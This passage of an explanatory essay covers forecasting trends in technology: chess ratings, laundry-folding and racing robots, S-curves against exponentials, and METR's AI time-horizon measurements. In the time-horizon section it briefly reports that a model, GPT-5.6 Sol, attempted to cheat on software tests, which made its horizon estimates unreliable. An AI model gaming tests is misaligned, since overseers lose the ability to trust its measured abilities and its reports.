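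*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 19 later models. Those trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored near zero on multi-step problems, and scores rose steeply above that level. In one group of problems, the last step was a simple division, which small models can usually manage. The researchers therefore suggested that errors had built up across the steps, not that larger models had acquired a new ability.

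Other researchers replied that some jumps remain after the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test on two sets of multiple-choice questions, scored both by accuracy and by continuous measures such as the probability a model gave to the correct option. Performance began to improve on every measure only when the model's average prediction error in training fell below a certain level.

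Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a reason why both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and a group that hadn't, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

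As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded at each size mostly rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between success and failure in a language model with about half a billion parameters, after they erased its last layers and retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of data. Developers can seldom afford to train a very large model more than once, so they see only one result at each size. A steady rise in the odds of success can therefore produce a real jump from one model to the next. The experiments used small models and partial retraining, so how often this happens at the largest scales is uncertain.

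*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

Even if researchers find a measure that rose smoothly before a jump, forecasters may not have been able to use it to predict the jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility of hindsight bias, since researchers may pick out such a measure only after seeing the jump. A forecaster needs to choose the measure in advance and know what level of it matters. In the peg example, the distance from the hole is useful only to someone who knows that the tolerance is 1 mm.

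### The human range

People tend to judge machines against human ability. A machine that is worse than any beginner seems unable to do the task at all, so its early gains attract little interest. In a 2008 essay on the risks of AI, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, though the two would be close together on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. A machine improving steadily could cross that short distance quickly, and its progress could seem sudden.

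How quickly a machine goes from an ordinary human level to the best human level depends on how many doublings separate the two and how long each doubling takes. Many recreational runners finish a half-marathon in about two hours, and the men's record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, so the best runner is a little over twice as fast. A machine that doubled its speed every year would go from the recreational pace to the record pace in about 13 months. If each doubling took ten years, it would need almost 11 years, and the public would have plenty of time to notice.

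News coverage of robot races fits the idea. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) compares the sprint, and a half-marathon four months earlier, with human records. But journalists also compare human athletes with record holders, and a few headlines can't show that the public ignored earlier progress. A proper test would measure attention over the whole period, including the years when the robots performed poorly. Human records are also a somewhat arbitrary benchmark for robots. At the half-marathon, the roboticist Zhao Mingguo told reporters that machines can easily surpass people in a single respect, as cars do.

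### Computer chess

Chess has an unusually good underlying measure. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score when a draw counts as half a point. A player whose opponent is rated D points higher can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Chess programs played people in rated tournaments from the 1960s, so their progress was public for three decades before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

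| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1,500 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,850 |

The ratings before 1997 are American ones, which ran somewhat higher than international ratings. Deep Blue had no official rating, so its figure is calculated from Kasparov's rating of about 2,795 and the machine's 3½ to 2½ win over him, a match of only six games. Even so, the ratings rise in a nearly straight line, by about 45 points a year.

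When a chess program's rating rises steadily, its results against one opponent change unevenly. A program gaining 45 points a year has an expected score of 7% against the champion ten years before their ratings are equal, 22% five years before, 50% when they are equal and 78% five years after. Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989 and Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, then lost the rematch 15 months later. Anyone who followed only the match winners saw two computer defeats and then a computer victory.

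The computing power behind the ratings grew exponentially. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second, Deep Thought about 700,000 and Deep Blue around 200 million. Computing power doubled roughly ten times in the 14 years from Belle to Deep Blue, and ratings rose about 60 points per doubling. Some of that gain came from programmers improving how the machines evaluated positions. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds by ten, so gaining 45 points a year multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.3 each year. The chess data therefore show a steady linear rise in rating, or equivalently an exponential rise in the odds, with no jump in 1997.

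Observers misjudged the pace of computer chess in both directions. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989. That same year, the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be champion, and he called the idea ridiculous. Deep Thought was then perhaps 250 rating points below him, a gap that would take five or six years to close at the usual rate of progress.

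Kurzweil's prediction was much better. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalled noticing that chess programs gained about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly changed, and projecting that the programs would overtake humans in 1998. Although he is a famous critic of linear thinking, he got the date almost right by extending a straight line, which worked because the rating scale was already logarithmic.

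Chess supports the idea that people notice machines when they reach the human level, but machines did not pass through that level quickly. *Newsweek* put the 1997 match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", although the rise from a rating of 1,500 to 2,000 had been as large an improvement as any in the 1990s. Engines have gained several hundred points since then, with little public interest. Yet the climb from ordinary tournament player to champion took 30 years and was visible in the ratings.

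### Cloth folding

Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it has no fixed shape, and a crumpled towel hides its corners. In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed PR2 robot to pick up a towel it hadn't seen before, find the corners and fold it. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels, but took about 25 minutes per towel. A pass/fail score would already have been perfect in 2010, so it couldn't have shown the next 15 years of progress, which was better measured by speed and the variety of items folded.

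In 2022, a Berkeley system called SpeedFolding folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. Its developers reported 30–40 folds an hour, compared with three to six in earlier work.

The results for 2025 and 2026 come mainly from companies. Epoch AI reports that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. An improved version folds about 40 shirts an hour. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

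| Year | System | Item | Time per item | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Berkeley PR2 | Towels | 25 minutes | 50 of 50 |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | Garments | Under 2 minutes | 93% |
| 2025–26 | DYNA-1 | Napkins | 1.7 minutes | 99.4% |
| 2025–26 | DYNA-1i | Shirts | 1.5 minutes | Not given |

Robots are still slower than people. Physical Intelligence's robot takes about five times as long as a person on simple items and at least ten times as long on jeans. Epoch AI says DYNA's napkin robot worked at about 60% of human speed. At one napkin every 1.7 minutes, that would mean a person needs about a minute per napkin. That is slow unless the fold is elaborate, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

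Insofar as towels can be compared with shirts, robots' folding speed jumped with SpeedFolding in 2022 and has nearly plateaued since. Someone who saw only the PR2 result and the latest shirt result could instead infer steady exponential growth. Between those two results, the time per item fell from 25 minutes to 1.5, a factor of about 16, which is four doublings of speed in roughly 16 years, or one every four years. The PR2 folded about 2.4 towels an hour, so at that pace robots would have folded about 19 items an hour in 2022. Systems before SpeedFolding were well below this rate, and SpeedFolding was well above it. Since then, companies have mainly improved reliability, endurance and range rather than speed.

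Compounding explains part of the later progress, because a small gain in the success rate per item can greatly raise the chance of a run without failures. At 95% success per T-shirt, a robot has a 36% chance of folding a load of 20 without a failure. At 99.4%, the chance is 89%. But a laundry doesn't need a perfect run. DYNA's success rate implies about five bad napkins out of 850, and the robot carried on after each of them. In a commercial laundry, its system folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard. A badly folded towel can go back on the pile, so folding robots were deployed at a success rate that would be too low for a 200-step assembly.

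The record of what people expected is patchy. Understanding AI wrote in 2026 that folding a shirt had seemed "basically impossible" five years earlier and was now mundane. That is a recollection rather than a forecast made at the time, and research robots had already been folding towels and simple clothes for a decade by 2021. Some businesses had expected far too much. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers unveiled Laundroid, a laundry-folding cabinet that took several minutes per garment, in 2015 and went bankrupt in 2019. A product that folds clothes slowly enough may seem no better than one that can't fold them, so reaching a useful speed could look like gaining a new ability.

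### Humanoid running

In April 2025, humanoid robots ran a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that 21 robots started and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, Lightning, a robot made by the electronics company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It ran 3.2 times as fast as Tiangong and beat the human record by almost seven minutes.

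The robots also became more autonomous between the two races. The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026) reports that people remotely controlled all the robots in 2025, whereas about 40% of the 2026 field ran autonomously. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) likewise says that operators had to guide the 2025 robots throughout. To encourage autonomy, the 2026 organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the adjustment raised its time to about 58 minutes, so the autonomous Lightning took first place instead.

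The weighting doesn't explain the improvement, because remote-controlled robots also became more than three times as fast, with their best time falling from 2:40:42 to 48:19. A larger field probably helped, since 105 teams entered in 2026, up from 21 the year before, and the best of a larger group will usually be better. The winners in the two years were also different machines from different developers. An Honor engineer attributed Lightning's performance to its 95-centimetre legs and liquid cooling.

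Even the autonomous robots had human help. The rules allowed battery changes, and teams rescued robots that tripped over kerbs or overheated. One Honor robot hit a barricade near the end, and staff got it going again. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) identifies it as the overall winner, while The Straits Times says it was the fastest remote-controlled robot.

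The best 100 metres time improved by a similar amount between the first and second World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives the best time in 2025 as 21.50 seconds, which agrees with the "more than 20 seconds" in Understanding AI. (A later report, Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026), gives "over 12 seconds", apparently in error.) In August 2026, Tiangong robots ran 9.39 seconds on the 22nd and 8.86 on the 25th, as ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports. Tiangong Ultra won the final on the 26th in 8.64 seconds, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, though 8.86 is often quoted as the new record. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds.

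In Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint*, Tiangong's developer says it gave the robot better joints, a lighter structure and a streamlined body, and changed its autonomous navigation. The robot used to follow the lines on the track and now locates itself on a map. This suggests that Tiangong steered itself in both years, but it doesn't show what the rules required of other robots or whether those rules changed. The final times within one week are also weak evidence of the pace of technology, because teams can adjust a robot between heats.

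Observers in 2025 had reason to be unimpressed. After the first half-marathon, Alan Fern, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, told Reuters that the software for humanoid running had existed for more than five years and that such demonstrations showed little about useful work, though he made no prediction about the next year's times. His university had already contributed to the slow early progress in 2022, when its two-legged robot Cassie, which has no arms or upper body, set a record for bipedal robots by running 100 metres in 24.73 seconds.

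With Cassie included, the best average speed over 100 metres was about 4.0 metres a second in 2022, 4.7 in 2025 and 11.6 in 2026. It grew by about 5% a year for three years, then by about 150% in the next, which is a jump rather than growth by a constant percentage. But Cassie is a headless research robot, while companies built the later machines for racing, so some of the jump may come from companies deciding to compete. Two decades earlier, driving contests had produced a similar leap from one event to the next.

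The half-marathon has only two results, and many kinds of curve can pass through two points. If speed kept multiplying by 3.2 each year, the 2027 winner would finish in about 16 minutes, at 80 kilometres an hour. If speed rose by the same absolute amount again, the winner would take about 30 minutes. If robots were already close to a mechanical limit, the winner might take 48 minutes. The next race is on 18 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's call for teams, *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026).

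## How can an early exponential be told from a stall or an S-curve?

Two race results can't show whether robots' progress is exponential, S-shaped or stalled, and a longer record may not show it either. An S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential, and a noisy trend can pause for a year or two and then resume. Forecasters therefore need evidence beyond the record of past results, such as how similar trends turned out and what could stop this one.

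### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

The logistic S-curve described earlier, with level y and ceiling K, has a matching exponential, which is the path it would have followed if nothing had slowed it. The ratio of the two is

y / (matching exponential) = 1 − y/K

The growth rate, as a share of its original value, is also 1 − y/K.

| Level (% of ceiling) | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling times left until halfway |
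|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The S-curve's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, where the absolute gains start to shrink. At 5% of the ceiling, that point is still about four doubling times away, and the only sign of it is a 5% shortfall from exponential growth.

An S-curve's early shortfall from exponential growth is hard to detect because observers have to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides the shortfall. For a quantity at 5% of its ceiling, with data covering five doublings, a doubling time only 1.5% longer is enough to hide it. The data also can't distinguish one ceiling from another. A quantity at 5% of one ceiling is at 0.5% of a ceiling ten times higher, and the two curves would so far differ by less than 5%.

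### Forecasting from past dates

If one technology's early record can't settle the question, the records of many technologies may at least show how often trends continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer. They treated the logarithm of cost, c, as a random walk with drift:

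log c(t) = log c(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock. In this model a shock is permanent. A bad year doesn't make a good one more likely, so a forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from a line through all the old data.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at a past date, knowing only the latest six years of costs. They averaged the five yearly changes, projected that average forward and compared the result with what happened. Repeating this for every possible date gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. According to the model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, grows in proportion to

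τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast date. The τ²/m term comes from misestimating the average yearly change, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. When the estimate uses five yearly changes (m = 5), the typical error in log cost is about five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and about nine times as large 20 years ahead. With 16 changes, those multiples fall to about 4 and 6.5.

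The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by adding one parameter, which they fitted to the errors.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no statistically significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as it would be if some of the technologies were following S-curves. But few of the records were long enough to test such distant forecasts, so this is weak evidence.

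The selection of technologies probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond tested only the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, including the years they then tried to forecast. They dropped 13 others, among them nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A technology that improved for six years and then stalled might not have made the list, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies would make it.

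The model also helps to distinguish a stall from an ordinary bad year. Solar module costs fell by about 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of about 15%. With that much variation, the cost will rise in about one year in four even if the trend hasn't changed. The chance of no net fall over five years is about 7% if shocks are independent, and about 13% if they come in runs as Farmer and Lafond estimated. Transistor costs fell much faster relative to their yearly variation and would rise in only about one year in fifty, so a flat year is much stronger evidence of a stall for transistors than for solar modules.

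Farmer and Lafond's own solar forecast has a similarly wide range. Their central projection was that modules would cost about 80% less in 2030 than in 2013, but they gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much.

### Solar power, airspeed and iPods

Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that the amount of solar capacity installed worldwide each year would level off or even dip, but it kept growing while solar modules became cheaper. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations. If yearly installations stay level, total capacity grows linearly, so each edition came close to extrapolating total capacity linearly, or equivalently to placing the inflection point of an S-curve at the present.

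The agency describes its projections as scenarios that assume particular government policies, not as forecasts. Still, an unbiased forecaster should miss on both sides, and the agency kept missing on the same side. Alexander gives United Nations birth-rate projections as another example. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, and it didn't. Professional forecasters evidently damp trends too, as volunteers do in experiments.

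Aircraft speeds, by contrast, levelled off. Each generation of engines raised the record until designers had got most of the speed it could give, and then a new type of engine took over. The current record for jet aircraft dates from 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 flew at about 3,530 km/h. Nine years earlier, Clauser had written that predictions of aircraft speed always turned out too conservative. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15 rocket plane had flown about twice as fast in 1967. But the X-15 needed a bomber to carry it aloft, and nobody had enough use for a faster jet to pay for one.

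The roboticist Rodney Brooks described a more abrupt end to an exponential trend in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. When he ran a large laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much storage Apple offered in an iPod for $400 or less. It had risen from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and he asked them to imagine what people would do if it kept doubling. Doubling every year would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, and the actual pace of four doublings in five years would have given about 41,000. The best iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes and cost far more than $400.

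According to Brooks, growth in storage stopped because a pocket device could already hold all the music, photos and videos that a reasonable person wanted. Storage technology itself hadn't reached a limit. The comparison also involves two technologies, since the 2007 iPod used a hard disk and the iPhone used flash memory. Brooks objected more generally that people who make exponential arguments assume growth will continue, when it can collapse at a physical limit or when there is no longer an economic reason to pay for more. He also thought that the recent success of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was an isolated event after 30 years of work, and that people were wrong to expect similar gains at regular intervals.

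No one could have told these cases apart by their curves alone. Demand probably made much of the difference. As solar modules got cheaper, they became worth buying in more places, which brought in new customers. Each doubling of iPod storage, by contrast, was worth less to buyers than the one before.

### AI time horizons

Brooks's view of AI can now be checked against a series that began after he wrote. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, estimates the time horizons of AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person a time t:

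p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
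| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

Every row except the last comes from METR's January 2026 recalculation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a later correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes that correction.

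METR first estimated, in March 2025, that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After it revised its tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale fit those three measures best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

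The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to a little over seven if METR leaves out the tasks it has published. It also falls, to nine hours, if METR counts every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The extra passes lower the estimate because the curve becomes steeper when it doesn't have to account for a few failures on easy tasks.

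In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, and the same reasoning partly answers this objection. Horizons are much shorter at 80% success, but METR finds a similar trend there, so with a stricter bar AI reaches a given horizon later, but the growth doesn't slow.

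An error that changes with task length is more serious. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so some of the growth between them may come from using task length as the scale rather than from better models.

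Tasks long enough to test the newest models then began to run out. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five tasks are that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Depending on which one they chose, an observer could have claimed that progress had stalled or that it had sped up sharply.

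Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

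### The Wharton fit

In February 2026, just before METR published its result for Opus 4.6, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's series of horizons might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

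The researchers don't state the ceiling in words, but one can estimate it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models released around the time of the fitted curve's inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in the older METR data that the researchers used. The curve was typically within about five minutes of the data, so its ceiling must have been around 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

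METR had already published a figure above the paper's estimated ceiling. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, it added Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. The paper's data didn't include that model, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone didn't disprove the curve. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Opus 4.6. Its corrected horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, five hours, is well above it. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that had raised the estimates for recent models by at most 55%, too little to explain the gap.

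The fitting method probably contributed to the early inflection point. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a horizon of 170 minutes counted as 17 minutes, more than three times GPT-4's entire horizon. The last few models therefore largely determined the curve. Those models had come out within a few months of one another, and an exponential looks almost straight over so short a period. A logistic curve also has a nearly straight middle after a flat start.

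The paper's second model did better. It treats a language model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. The paper proves that a product of several staggered S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last component levels off. With a fixed number of components, the growth rate falls as each one saturates, so steady exponential growth needs new ones to keep arriving, as new engines did for aircraft. This second model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July, so the results from early 2026 provide little evidence against it. A proper test could begin only in the second half of the year, when METR's existing tasks were already too short. METR's November findings favour continued growth, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

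Ge and colleagues called their work a plausible alternative to the exponential rather than a rigorous forecast, and acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. But they claim in the abstract that the data don't support exponential growth, and they gave the ICML conference version a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The original exponential also turned out too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and doubling every 196 days gives about three and a half hours a year later, but METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even a METR employee, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, found that forecasts made on 14 January for the whole of 2026 were much too conservative a month later.

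More careful statistics don't settle the shape of the curve either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a reanalysis in which an exponential, two faster-than-exponential curves and a levelling curve all fit METR's revised data about equally well. The exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and one of the faster curves reached it in November 2027, but the levelling curve almost never did. METR rejects the logistic curve because it sees no sign of slowing. It also warns that when only the left side of the curve can be fitted, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

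Growth in test results also needn't carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its employees' real research tasks and reports that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both results could be right, since METR's main series uses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark.

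### Alexander's rule for unexplained trends

Alexander used the Wharton curve as his leading example of a premature S-curve. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that this says nothing about when. Someone who understands what drives a trend should use that knowledge. For someone who doesn't, he recommends a rule he calls Lindy's law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, the probability that it lasts at least t more is

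T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend continues for at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78%.

The formula assumes only that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A trend that is T years old will last at least t more years exactly when that share is no greater than T/(T + t), which also has probability T/(T + t).

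The answer depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Chosen start | Years so far in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's success in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Alexander's start of the current era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| METR's faster growth, 2024 | 2 | 50% |

Each start date is defensible, but each marks the start of a different trend. The rule gives the time until a trend changes shape, and speeding up is also a change of shape. If horizons started doubling faster in 2024, the trend that began in 2019 has already ended, by speeding up rather than slowing down as sceptics expected.

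Alexander says that a trend will continue "on average" for as long as it has already lasted. Under his formula, that is true of the median but not of the mean. Half of all seven-year trends would last at least seven more years, but a few would last so long that the mean is infinite. Squaring the formula makes the mean seven years, but it also raises the chance of the trend ending within two years from 22% to 40%. The rule of thumb alone doesn't determine which number is right.

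The assumption that people observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People look up a trend's history when it has become striking, or when they suspect it is about to break. Either habit makes the moment unrepresentative, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the answer.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecasts that AI progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, based on how developers allocate their computing power. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts, started with a small share of that computing power, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. This is a better argument for slowing than a fitted S-curve because it gives a cause that people can check.

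Other evidence points towards faster growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a METR finding that the AI company Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing part of the research. If that feedback strengthens, horizons could keep growing exponentially or faster even as reinforcement learning reaches the limit of its budget. Alexander's 22% accounts for neither the feedback nor the budget limit, so it is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about them.

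### Practical checks

One way to test for an S-curve is to plot the percentage growth rate against the level reached. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. If recent growth rates are no lower than earlier ones, there is no sign of a ceiling in the data, and any fitted ceiling comes from noise or from the choice of curve. The growth rates in METR's data had been rising when the Wharton researchers fitted their S-curve.

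It also helps to work out in advance how long a pause would have to last to suggest a stall. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If two estimates have independent errors, noise alone could make them differ by a factor of about 2.7, which is nearly six months of growth at a four-month doubling time. A flat quarter would therefore be weak evidence of a stall. Even a few flat years wouldn't be conclusive for solar modules.

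Forecasters can test a curve by fitting it without the latest data, as Farmer and Lafond did, and checking whether it predicts those data. They can also fit it once to the raw numbers and once to their logarithms. If the inflection point differs by years between the two fits, the estimate depends heavily on the fitting method. A ceiling that rises with every new data point is another warning sign, and the *World Energy Outlook*'s solar projections showed this pattern for years.

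Scores can level off because a test has an upper limit, even while the technology improves. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and a test whose longest task takes 30 hours can't show whether a model could complete a 300-hour one. When scores flatten near the top of a test, the next step is to find a harder test, as METR did in November 2026.

Finally, a forecaster can ask what the next doubling would require and who would pay for it. In 2007, a forecaster could have learned more about the iPod's future by asking how much music people owned than by collecting another year of storage figures.

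## Which parts of robotics are improving exponentially?

Several parts of robotics have grown roughly exponentially, but at very different rates. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of humanoid robots built each year doubled about every six months, and the number of robotic arms about every eight years. The time Tesla's driver-assistance software could drive without human help doubled about every 20 months. There is no comparable series for manipulation, which most physical work requires. Researchers have instead measured how a robot's errors fall as it trains on more data. Converting that into a rate of progress over time requires knowing how fast the data will grow.

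### Driving

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time-horizon method from software to other fields. The horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a driver has to supervise, doubled about every 20 months. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions doubled every two to six months.

METR had no set of timed tasks for cars. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement, in which the system stops driving and the person takes over, as success at an hour-long task. The distances came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines drivers' survey answers with data from two tracking apps. METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with k hours between them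 on average, the chance of driving for t hours without one is e^(−t/k). It falls to 50% at

h = k · ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

A car that averaged 200 miles between disengagements, with half of those miles in the city, would need five hours to cover that distance. Its 50% horizon would therefore be about three and a half hours.

Errors in the assumed speeds wouldn't change the doubling time. Changes in who uses the system, and where, are a more serious problem. METR notes that people may use the system only in conditions they know it can handle. If they become more confident and try harder roads, the data will understate the improvement. Tesla probably wasn't the leader. METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was far ahead, but Waymo didn't publish the necessary data.

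METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but that doesn't prove it was exponential in all of them. At 20 months per doubling, four years of data cover only 2.4 doublings. Over that period, a straight line between the first and last points would be at most about 40% above the exponential curve, a gap that is easy to miss in noisy data. METR also suspected that researchers tend to build tests for abilities that are about to improve.

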